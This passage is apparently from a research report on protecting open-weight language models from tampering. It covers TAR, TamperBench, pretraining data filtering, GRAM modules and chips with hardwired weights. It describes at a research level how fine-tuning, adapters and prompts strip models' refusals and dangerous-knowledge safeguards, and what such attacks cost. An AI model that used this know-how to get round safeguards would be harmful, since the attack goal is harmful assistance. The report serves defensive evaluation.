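| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR was a large improvement on earlier methods. RMU, an unlearning method, also brought biosecurity accuracy down to about 31%, but accuracy averaged 65% after the attacks. TAR also generalised somewhat, as the model was trained against attacks of only 64 steps and withstood many that were several times longer.

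But the averages make TAR look stronger than it was, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Eight of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised the model's accuracy above 40%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, almost as high as the unprotected model's.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against a model trained with TAR, compared with 73% against the ordinary model. The model's score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

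### Running the same attacks again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Google independently tested TAR's biosecurity model. They repeated three attacks from the preprint with the original code and settings, running each five times and varying only the randomness in the training, such as the order of the examples. Some runs failed, as the preprint had reported, but for all three attacks, the best of the five runs brought accuracy back above 60%.

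Tamirisa and colleagues looked into this and found a software fault. The tests had presented the training examples only in orders that the model had already seen during training against simulated attacks. After they corrected the fault, the protection was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but by step 1,000 it varied from run to run.

Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their claim accordingly. In the preprint, they had written that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the conference version, they wrote "hundreds of steps". Qi's team ran all its attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so its results do not directly contradict the reduced claim. But resisting hundreds of steps offers little security, because an attacker whose first 500 steps fail can keep going.

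The first TAR model also failed without any tampering. When Qi and colleagues asked it the biosecurity questions in an ordinary chat format, its accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The ordinary texts that TAR was supposed to preserve had contained a lot of the restricted material. Tamirisa's team cleaned the texts and trained a second model, which did not have this fault but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

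Qi's team also found that TAR had damaged abilities that the original tests did not cover. The second model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and its score on programming problems fell from 55% to 21%. It also fully complied with 19% of a set of requests for help with other kinds of harm, up from 4% before TAR. Using TAR to protect one dangerous subject could therefore weaken a model's refusals on others.

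TAR does not seem to have erased the dangerous knowledge. Much of the model's accuracy came back even when Qi's team fine-tuned it on text containing none of the restricted material. They found the same with RepNoise, another defence, which largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe their defences the way safe makers do. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly say which kinds of tampering a model had resisted and for how long. But a safe's owner may notice the burglar within those 15 minutes, while nobody watches a person fine-tune a downloaded model at home.

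### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

These disagreements were hard to settle because each team used its own attacks and measurements. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues therefore built a common test in *TAMPERBENCH* (2026), which they presented at the KDD conference that August. They applied it to 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to be more robust, including one trained with TAR.

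The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Two imitated a user who customises a model for a harmless purpose, six fine-tuned it on harmful material, and one altered its internal state while it was running. For each combination of model and method, an automatic search tried 40 settings, making about 7,500 trials in total. This addresses much of the problem that Qi's team found, because a defence can't pass merely by surviving one attempt with poorly chosen settings.

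They scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for an answer that was fully compliant, specific and convincing. They counted only settings that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this cap, the search could pick a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to be useful. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

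The most effective tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 for all 21 models. For every model, the researchers found a way to get detailed, cooperative answers to harmful requests with little loss of general ability. The score also reflects the quality of the answers, so 0.74 doesn't mean that a model answered 74% of the requests. Nor does a high score mean that the instructions would have worked, because an answer can be convincing and wrong. Tampering doesn't always account for the whole score, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards.

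TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. Before tampering, the protected model's general-knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 without TAR. Roughly 8 of the 27 percentage points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would choose such a model when they could download the ordinary version, so its modest resistance to tampering would protect very little.

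Hossain's team then applied seven defences to three models themselves and got similar results. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge, but harmfulness after tampering still averaged at least 0.70.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which was limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, harmfulness following this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence. Defences like Booster may therefore suit a company that sells fine-tuning of a hosted model, since it can limit the number of steps and screen the data. A developer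 who publishes the weights cannot limit attackers' steps. These defences may also protect users who accidentally damage a model's refusals.

The study has limits. It measured refusals, whereas TAR's best results concerned dangerous knowledge. It did not test models whose developers had filtered such knowledge out of the training data. Filtering withstands fine-tuning longer than unlearning does, according to *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Most of the models were also small. A few attempts on larger ones reached a harmfulness of 0.88 with a 32-billion-weight model and 0.93 with a 70-billion-weight model, so size alone does not appear to help.

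*TamperTest*, a second framework, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after, so it can show how long a safeguard lasted as well as whether it failed. It too found failures in existing defences.

### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars. They also found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

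The measurements by Qi and colleagues support the low estimate. Their attacks on TAR took very roughly 4 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, less than half its listed maximum, would need about 20 minutes to two hours. Meta reported using 1.3 million H100 hours to pretrain the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Restoring the restricted knowledge therefore took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing used in pretraining.

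The defender also uses more computation than the attacker. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps total 48,000 steps on a machine with eight data-centre chips, not counting the adjustments after each round. Qi's team broke the resulting defence in 1,000 steps. The comparison is rough because the steps may have differed in size, but the difference is large.

More durable defences would help only if they withstood far more training. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 training steps on a small model cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, an attacker could spend $20,000 to undo a defence that lasted a million steps. Each step costs more on a larger model, but nobody has carefully studied how the number of steps needed to undo a defence grows with model size. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* explains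 that some tampering needs no training at all and costs even less.

Concordia AI and Z.AI note that fine-tuning or even running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which puts tampering beyond many would-be attackers. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

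### Repairing and recalling a model

A model that resists retraining may also resist repairs by its owner, though this is largely an inference because none of these studies tested whether a developer could correct a mistake in a protected model. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that some changes remain possible. When they fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on biosecurity questions rose by only two percentage points.

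Changes closer to the restricted subject are likely to be harder to make. Tamirisa's team warns that the model may perform badly if a user's training data includes restricted material, even by accident. For example, a university that wanted to fix the garbled answers about microbiology would have to fine-tune the model on biology, and some of that text might resemble the material that TAR had trained the model to resist.

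The original developer is in a better position, because it can keep a copy from before the tamper-resistance training and start again. Tamirisa's team did this when it replaced its first model. During development, the team had also strengthened TAR by including in its simulated attacks a type that had broken an earlier version, which reduced the model's accuracy after that attack from 59% to 30%. Existing defences are also weak enough that an owner could probably undo them the way an attacker would. The conflict between resistance and repair would become serious only if a defence worked much better than TAR.

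The developer's larger problem is that it can't recall a published model such as gpt-oss-120b. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a corrected version reaches only those who choose to adopt it. Someone who wants weak safeguards will keep the old one.

Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore recommend that developers consider releasing a model in stages, and give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. In August 2026, Z.AI announced that selected security partners would test the model first, that wider access through its servers would follow, and that it would publish the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI has an interest in presenting its release as a good example, but the order is sensible because the company can still correct any faults the early testers find.

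## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and similar defences try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead remove texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, because training the model to stop refusing doesn't supply that knowledge.

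In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to weapons out of models' training data. These models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. But that much fine-tuning costs less than $100 for anyone who already has suitable texts.

### How the filter worked

The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion tokens contained more specialised and instructive text than the rest.

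The full filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, judged whether each flagged document was really about the dangerous subject. Harmless ones could go back into the training data.

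The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the last part. A weaker version used the second stage only in the last part, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Checking the flagged documents took 0.83% of the computing used to train a model.

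For comparison, the researchers trained an identical model on unfiltered data. They then protected copies of it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous text. They left out TAR because it needs a lot of computing power and had done badly in earlier tests.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. Always picking the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

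### What the filtered models withstood

Before any tampering, the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss in the filtered models' skills unrelated to biology, whereas TAR had damaged them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific texts about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not raise their scores, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking. Qi and colleagues had used unrelated text to recover much of what TAR suppressed, so the filtered models' unchanged scores are good evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

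O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, and they expect finding good texts to be the harder task. The dataset and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost only about $50. An attacker who had collected the texts could also share them, so the need to collect them hinders the first attacker much more than later ones.

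### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

The researchers point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to repeat it. This is reassuring if the user wants a single fact, but less so if a more capable model can combine many papers and work out what to do with them. The researchers could not test that possibility with these small models.

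Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, which filtering had not done. Models with both defences also better resisted attacks on their internal state and prompts containing example answers. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than if it had simply not been taught the subject. They found no convincing benefit, and the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that the texts made the models attend more to biology, which helped them guess.

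### How strong the other evidence is

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, calls filtering "one of the most durable defenses currently available". It cites three studies as evidence that filtered models resist fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, but only *Deep Ignorance* clearly supports that claim.

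In another of the three, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss elsewhere, but they did not test fine-tuning.

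The remaining study, by Maini and colleagues, filtered out harmful text more generally. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked that study's models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn those only from a small share of documents, whereas it can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering can't replace training a model to refuse.

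Two studies that the framework does not cite for this claim support it better, although they used smaller models and treated medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual medical words and phrases with removing whole documents. Removing words and phrases left their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo this filtering as to undo unlearning. Filtering whole documents, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning.

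Glarou and Jaggi went further and used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text badly, alternating this with ordinary pretraining. At about one billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, about twentyfold, but from a very low starting point. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on 2.09 million tokens would take an H100 about half a minute.

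These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its model could answer expert questions. A developer can't assume that a filtered model will withstand hundreds of millions of tokens of further training.

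Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability and cost less than $80 for the largest model, which has three billion weights. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

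### Larger models

Nobody has published a test of how well filtering resists tampering at frontier scale. The *Deep Ignorance* models are the largest in these fine-tuning studies, and each took roughly 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than 1/4,000 of the 10^26 cap in the FlexHEG example. Several leading companies had said by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

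Casper and colleagues report that a team studying OpenAI's gpt-oss, a larger model, found its filtering ineffective. Companies publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't easily tell whether the failure was due to the model's size or the filter's quality.

The smaller studies give some reason for optimism about larger models. In Rathi and Radford's tests and the protein tests, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models took more training to restore, and think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. However, they found that the fine-tuning needed, as a share of pretraining, rose with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that it fell. Extrapolating from three billion weights to several hundred billion would be risky when the two studies found opposite trends.

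### Repairing a bad filter

A developer can't fully test a filter without training a model on the filtered data. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. A filter's performance on sample documents may not predict its effect on the model. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier that had scored best on such samples to their filter, the resulting model answered questions about weapons slightly better than one trained without filtering.

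Filtering out too much training data is easier to fix than filtering out too little. If the filter removes too much, the developer can fine-tune the model on the missing texts. If it removes too little, the developer has to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the subject, and an attacker can easily reverse unlearning.

The first repair is the same process an attacker would use. A vaccine laboratory restoring a model's knowledge of virology would collect texts and fine-tune the model on them, at about the same cost as an attacker. If researchers made filtering much harder to undo, they would make the laboratory's legitimate work harder too.

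Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data denies it to defenders as well as attackers until somebody restores it. Vaccine makers need some of the same biology as weapon makers, and people who protect computer systems need to know how others break into them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could let trusted users connect it to a restricted database. This would turn the model's ability to use information in a prompt into an advantage.

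Developers may still be able to add refusals after filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Knowledge in separable parts

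A developer could train separate versions of a model, with and without dangerous knowledge, for different users, but this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, which puts the dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can remove.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject, spread throughout the model. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the rest of the model learns normally, usually with the modules switched off. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's specialist knowledge of virology.

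The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. A single training run allows all 16 combinations of kept and deleted modules, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. The method also worked in models with 50 million to five billion weights.

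GRAM could make filtering mistakes less serious as well. When the researchers left half the training data without labels showing which texts were sensitive, GRAM isolated the dangerous knowledge better than filtering did. A developer who had withheld too much could also release a module later without retraining the model.

To withhold a subject from an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete that subject's module before publishing the weights, because users could turn a disabled module back on. The developer could then offer the complete model to vetted laboratories, preferably on the developer's own servers. If the module leaked, anyone with a copy of the public model could add it back.

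The evidence that attackers can't rebuild a deleted module is limited. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and expect that more fine-tuning would partly restore the missing knowledge. They tested how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. They also have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

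Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate them cleanly.

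## Language models wired into a chip

Filtering and tamper-resistant training both leave a model's weights in a file, which anyone who has a copy can edit. A manufacturer can prevent this by building the weights into a chip's circuits. In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas released such a chip, the HC1, which runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas built it for speed and low cost, not for safety. Nobody can rewrite the weights in an HC1, but users can still change how the model behaves, and a fault in the weights stays in every chip.

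### How weights become circuits

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware multiplies numbers by the model's weights. An ordinary AI chip keeps the weights in separate memory and fetches them again for every token, which takes a lot of time and energy.

The HC1 stores its weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it makes the chip. Factories print chips in layers, using a stencil called a photomask for each layer, and the printed pattern determines the weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, as saying that a single transistor can store a weight and multiply by it, though he would not explain how. To wire in a different model, Taalas changes two of the chip's layers. The chip has more than 100, according to SiliconANGLE's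 *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months.

The chip also has some rewritable memory, which holds the model's record of the current conversation and any adapters that a user has added.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports a speed of 17,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 words) a second for one user, nearly ten times that of the fastest competing system. He says the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as competing systems and uses a tenth of the power. These are Taalas's own measurements, but the speed is believable because heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot, as reported in *AI inference cast in silicon*.

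Meta published Llama's weights at 16 bits each, and Taalas rounded them to 3 or 6 bits to achieve this. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values. Bajic admits that the rounding makes the answers somewhat worse.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tried to measure the loss from outside. They asked Taalas's service to continue the openings of public documents, then compared its word choices with those of the original Llama and 35 rounded versions. They estimate that the model in the chip is 14.6% worse at predicting text than the original, which has eight billion weights, and about as good as a model with 1.7 billion. They are designing a rival chip, so they have an interest in the result. They measured only prediction, and a rounded model may not decline exactly the same requests as the original. A manufacturer that cared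 about refusals would therefore have to test the rounded version before ordering the photomasks.

Bajic's case for the chip is that AI answers too slowly and costs too much, and it does not involve tampering. AMD (2026) also gave performance and efficiency as its reasons when it agreed on 6 August 2026 to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to sell systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own AI chips.

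### What the owner can still change

An adapter adds a correction to the model's calculations. Suppose that *W* is one of the model's tables of weights and *x* is the list of numbers going into it. Without an adapter, the hardware calculates *W·x*. With one, it calculates:

```
y = W·x + B·(A·x)
```

*A* and *B* are two much smaller tables in rewritable memory. *W* does not change, but the result is the same as if somebody had replaced it with *W + B·A*. Some tables in Llama 3.1 8B measure 4,096 by 4,096, or almost 17 million weights. A typical adapter for such a table, with *A* and *B* each 16 numbers wide, has about 131,000 weights.

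The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* notes that even large adapters can be used with the chip's fixed weights. Lermen and colleagues undid a larger Llama model's safety training with the same kind of adapter, and small models lose their safeguards at least as easily. Every HC1 contains the same weights, so an adapter that removed one chip's refusals would work on all of them.

Whether an attacker could load such an adapter depends on who has the chip. Taalas first offered the HC1 as a chatbot and an online service, so it kept the hardware and could decide which adapters to run. That protection comes from hosting and would work equally well with an ordinary chip. A customer who owned the cards could load any adapter, unless the hardware accepted only adapters signed by Taalas. The constraint would then depend on a signature check and a secret key, as it does with firmware. Taalas could also remove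 support for adapters, but it would lose its cheapest way of correcting the model.

Users can also try to get around the model's constraints through prompts, because the HC1 has to accept whatever they type. They can try to persuade the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or give it dangerous information to work with. An operator can put a filter in front of the model, but the server's owner can switch the filter off.

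An attacker does not need the chip in any case. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 2024, and anyone can download them and fine-tune away the refusals. Heise online points out that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. Fixing the weights in the HC1 therefore does not stop anyone from altering the model and running it on other hardware, though they give up the chip's speed.

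Wiring a model into a chip would protect it more if the developer had never published the weights. The Next Platform has speculated that Anthropic or OpenAI could order chips for their own models. A buyer could not fine-tune such a model's original weights without first reading them out of the circuits, which would take laboratory equipment. But every chip sold would contain a physical copy of the secret weights, and the tamper response that erases a stored key couldn't erase weights that are part of the wiring. If one laboratory read the weights and published them, the developer would be in the same position as if it had released an open-weight model.

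### Where fixed weights do help

A wired chip protects its owner against intruders. Someone who broke into the server could not plant a lasting change in the base model the way Sednit did in PC firmware. They could load a malicious adapter into the chip's rewritable memory, but that memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the owner could remove the adapter by turning the chip off and keeping the server from loading it again.

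The design also limits computing much more than it limits behaviour. An HC1 can't train a model or run a different one, so a smuggler with 1,000 of them would have only 1,000 very fast copies of an old Llama model. Unlike the graphics cards with Nvidia's mining limiter, the HC1 has no hidden capacity to unlock. The smuggler could still use the chips to produce huge amounts of text quickly and train another model on it elsewhere, though text from a model of this quality would not be very useful for training.

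This assessment is based on how mask ROM generally works, because Taalas has kept its design details secret. Bajic's launch post gives figures for speed, cost and power but doesn't describe any attempt to tamper with the chip. A buyer who wanted the HC1 for its security would have to commission a tampering test.

### A design that puts the weights in the wires

In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked out what it would take to wire in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many weights as the HC1's model. They completed a detailed layout and simulated it, but did not manufacture the chip.

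Building a separate circuit for each weight, the obvious method, would be far too expensive. The circuits would cover about 176,000 square millimetres, more than 200 times the area of an HC1. No single photomask can print an area that large, and each part of the model has different weights, so the factory would need more than 200 different sets of masks. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at over $6 billion.

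Their solution relies on gpt-oss-120b's 4-bit weights, which have only 16 possible values. Calculating 3*a* + 5*b* + 3*c* takes three multiplications, but the equivalent 3(*a* + *c*) + 5*b* takes two. In the proposed chip, wires carry all the inputs that share a weight to the same circuit, so each wire's route records the weight. The circuit adds up its inputs and multiplies once, so a calculation with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

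The model would fit on 16 chips that differ only in a few upper layers of wiring, so they could share 60 of their 70 photomasks, including all the most expensive ones. Sharing them would cut the cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million. Liu and colleagues estimate a total initial cost of $184 million.

To update the weights, the manufacturer would have to make new wiring layers and new chips, at an estimated $44.3 million each time. Liu and colleagues assume one update a year and expect the system to cost $274.8 million over three years, including two updates, compared with $530.4 million for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips doing the same work. By their figures, the wired system would stay cheaper with up to seven updates in the three years, or about one every five months.

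Even that may be too optimistic. Liu and colleagues count each H100 as producing only 45 tokens a second, but a chip like that usually produces far more when it serves many people at once. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested a newer Nvidia chip with a small model, its total output rose more than fivefold as the number of users went from one to 16. If fewer GPUs could do the same work, it would take fewer updates to cancel the saving.

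The published design has no adapters, which Liu and colleagues leave for later work. This makes it harder to tamper with than the HC1, because an owner could not load an adapter that removes the model's refusals. It is also harder to correct, because the developer could not send out an adapter to repair them.

### Exstill: a fixed structure with loadable weights

Exstill, Manohararajah and Thangarasa's proposed design, instead keeps the weights in rewritable memory. Its circuits fix the model's structure, including the order of the calculations and the size of each layer. Switching to a new model with the same structure therefore requires "a training run rather than a new chip". They describe chips built for a single model as "obsolete the moment the model changes".

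Exstill also exists only as a design. Its designers estimate that the smaller of its two versions would run a model of 1.7 billion weights for 12 users at once, generating almost 20,000 tokens a second for each user. If they are right, a developer could get speeds like the HC1's without making the weights permanent, although on a smaller model, and speed would be a weak reason to accept a model that nobody can correct.

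| Design | What the circuits fix | What can change afterwards | How the developer corrects the model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | The structure and weights of Llama 3.1 8B | Adapters and prompts | An adapter, or a new chip in about two months | Working chip |
| Hardwired neurons | The structure and weights of gpt-oss-120b | Prompts | New chips, at about $44.3 million per update | Simulated design |
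| Exstill | The structure only | All the weights, and prompts | Loading new weights | Simulated design |

One planned use of Exstill is enforcing constraints on other models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained a guard model that screens prompts and answers in six languages, and they expect the chip to return each verdict within about a millisecond. The larger version was nearly as accurate as the best open guard model and wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Loadable weights suit a guard model because it has to be updated as new kinds of attack appear, but they also let whoever runs the server load a guard that approves everything.

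### A fault in every chip

If somebody finds a prompt that reliably gets instructions for a weapon out of a wired model, every unit has the same weakness, much as every early Nintendo Switch had the same flaw in its boot ROM. The manufacturer can offer an adapter that makes the model decline the prompt, or a filter, but both leave the fault in the chip, and an owner who wants the faulty behaviour can leave them out. Only a new chip removes the fault, and somebody has to persuade each owner to replace the old one.

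Taalas's two months is very quick for a new chip, but Anthropic changed three constraints on Claude Fable 5 in about the same time without replacing any hardware. The two months also don't include working out the correction, retraining the model or delivering the chips. Replacement would be harder for larger models. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would fill about 35 of Taalas's cards. Further training usually changes weights throughout a model, so all 35 would probably have to be replaced.

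Intel went through a replacement of this kind in 1994. Its Pentium processor divided numbers using a table built into the circuits, and Intel had left out several entries by mistake. Divisions that relied on a missing entry came out slightly wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed errors in his own research, traced them to the chip and told others that October.

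Intel had already found the fault and was correcting it in new chips. It said an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years, and at first it replaced the processor only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. On 12 December, IBM stopped shipping PCs with the chip. Eight days later, Intel offered a free replacement to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

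Programmers worked around the fault by checking for risky numbers before each division and adjusting them. This worked only in programs whose makers added the check, just as a filter protects only the servers that run it. Intel's next processor design, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load corrections to its microcode when it started.

Intel's faulty Pentium was easier to fix than a language model wired into a chip would be. A division problem has one right answer, so Intel could test a corrected Pentium and be confident that replacing the old one would fix the error. Nobody has a complete list of the requests a language model should decline, or a way to prove that it will decline them. A manufacturer might replace every chip to stop the model from complying with one harmful prompt, then learn of another a week later.

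### How often developers change their minds

A model that works as intended can also become unsuitable because its developer now wants it to behave differently. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The version published in 2023 was a list of separate principles, which a new version in January 2026 replaced with explanations of the reasons behind them. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and revised it several times over the next two years. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values and dropped much of the detailed advice on style.

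Liu and colleagues assume that a commercial language model is typically used for three years. If a chip were wired in early 2025 with a model trained on the Model Spec then in use, the model would still be following that version in early 2028. An adapter might add some of the newer guidance, but a filter could not, because it can block an answer but can't change how the model weighs an unfamiliar case.

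The Next Platform argues that this is less of a problem because major releases are becoming less frequent and people grow attached to the models they use. Many of OpenAI's customers complained when it moved them to GPT-5. A business that has spent months testing a model may well want one that never changes. But it can get the same stability from a saved copy of the weights, and it can still replace the copy if somebody finds a serious fault. That option matters because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that their developers have not noticed, which is a reason Anthropic's constitution gives for asking Claude not to undermine human oversight.

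Permanence would do little harm in a drafting model, a small model that speeds up a large one by predicting its next few tokens. The large model checks these predictions and keeps only those it accepts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa intend Exstill for this job, among others. If a drafting model wired into a chip had a fault, the large model would reject its bad predictions and the user would wait slightly longer for an answer. The developer could still correct the large model, which determines the final text.
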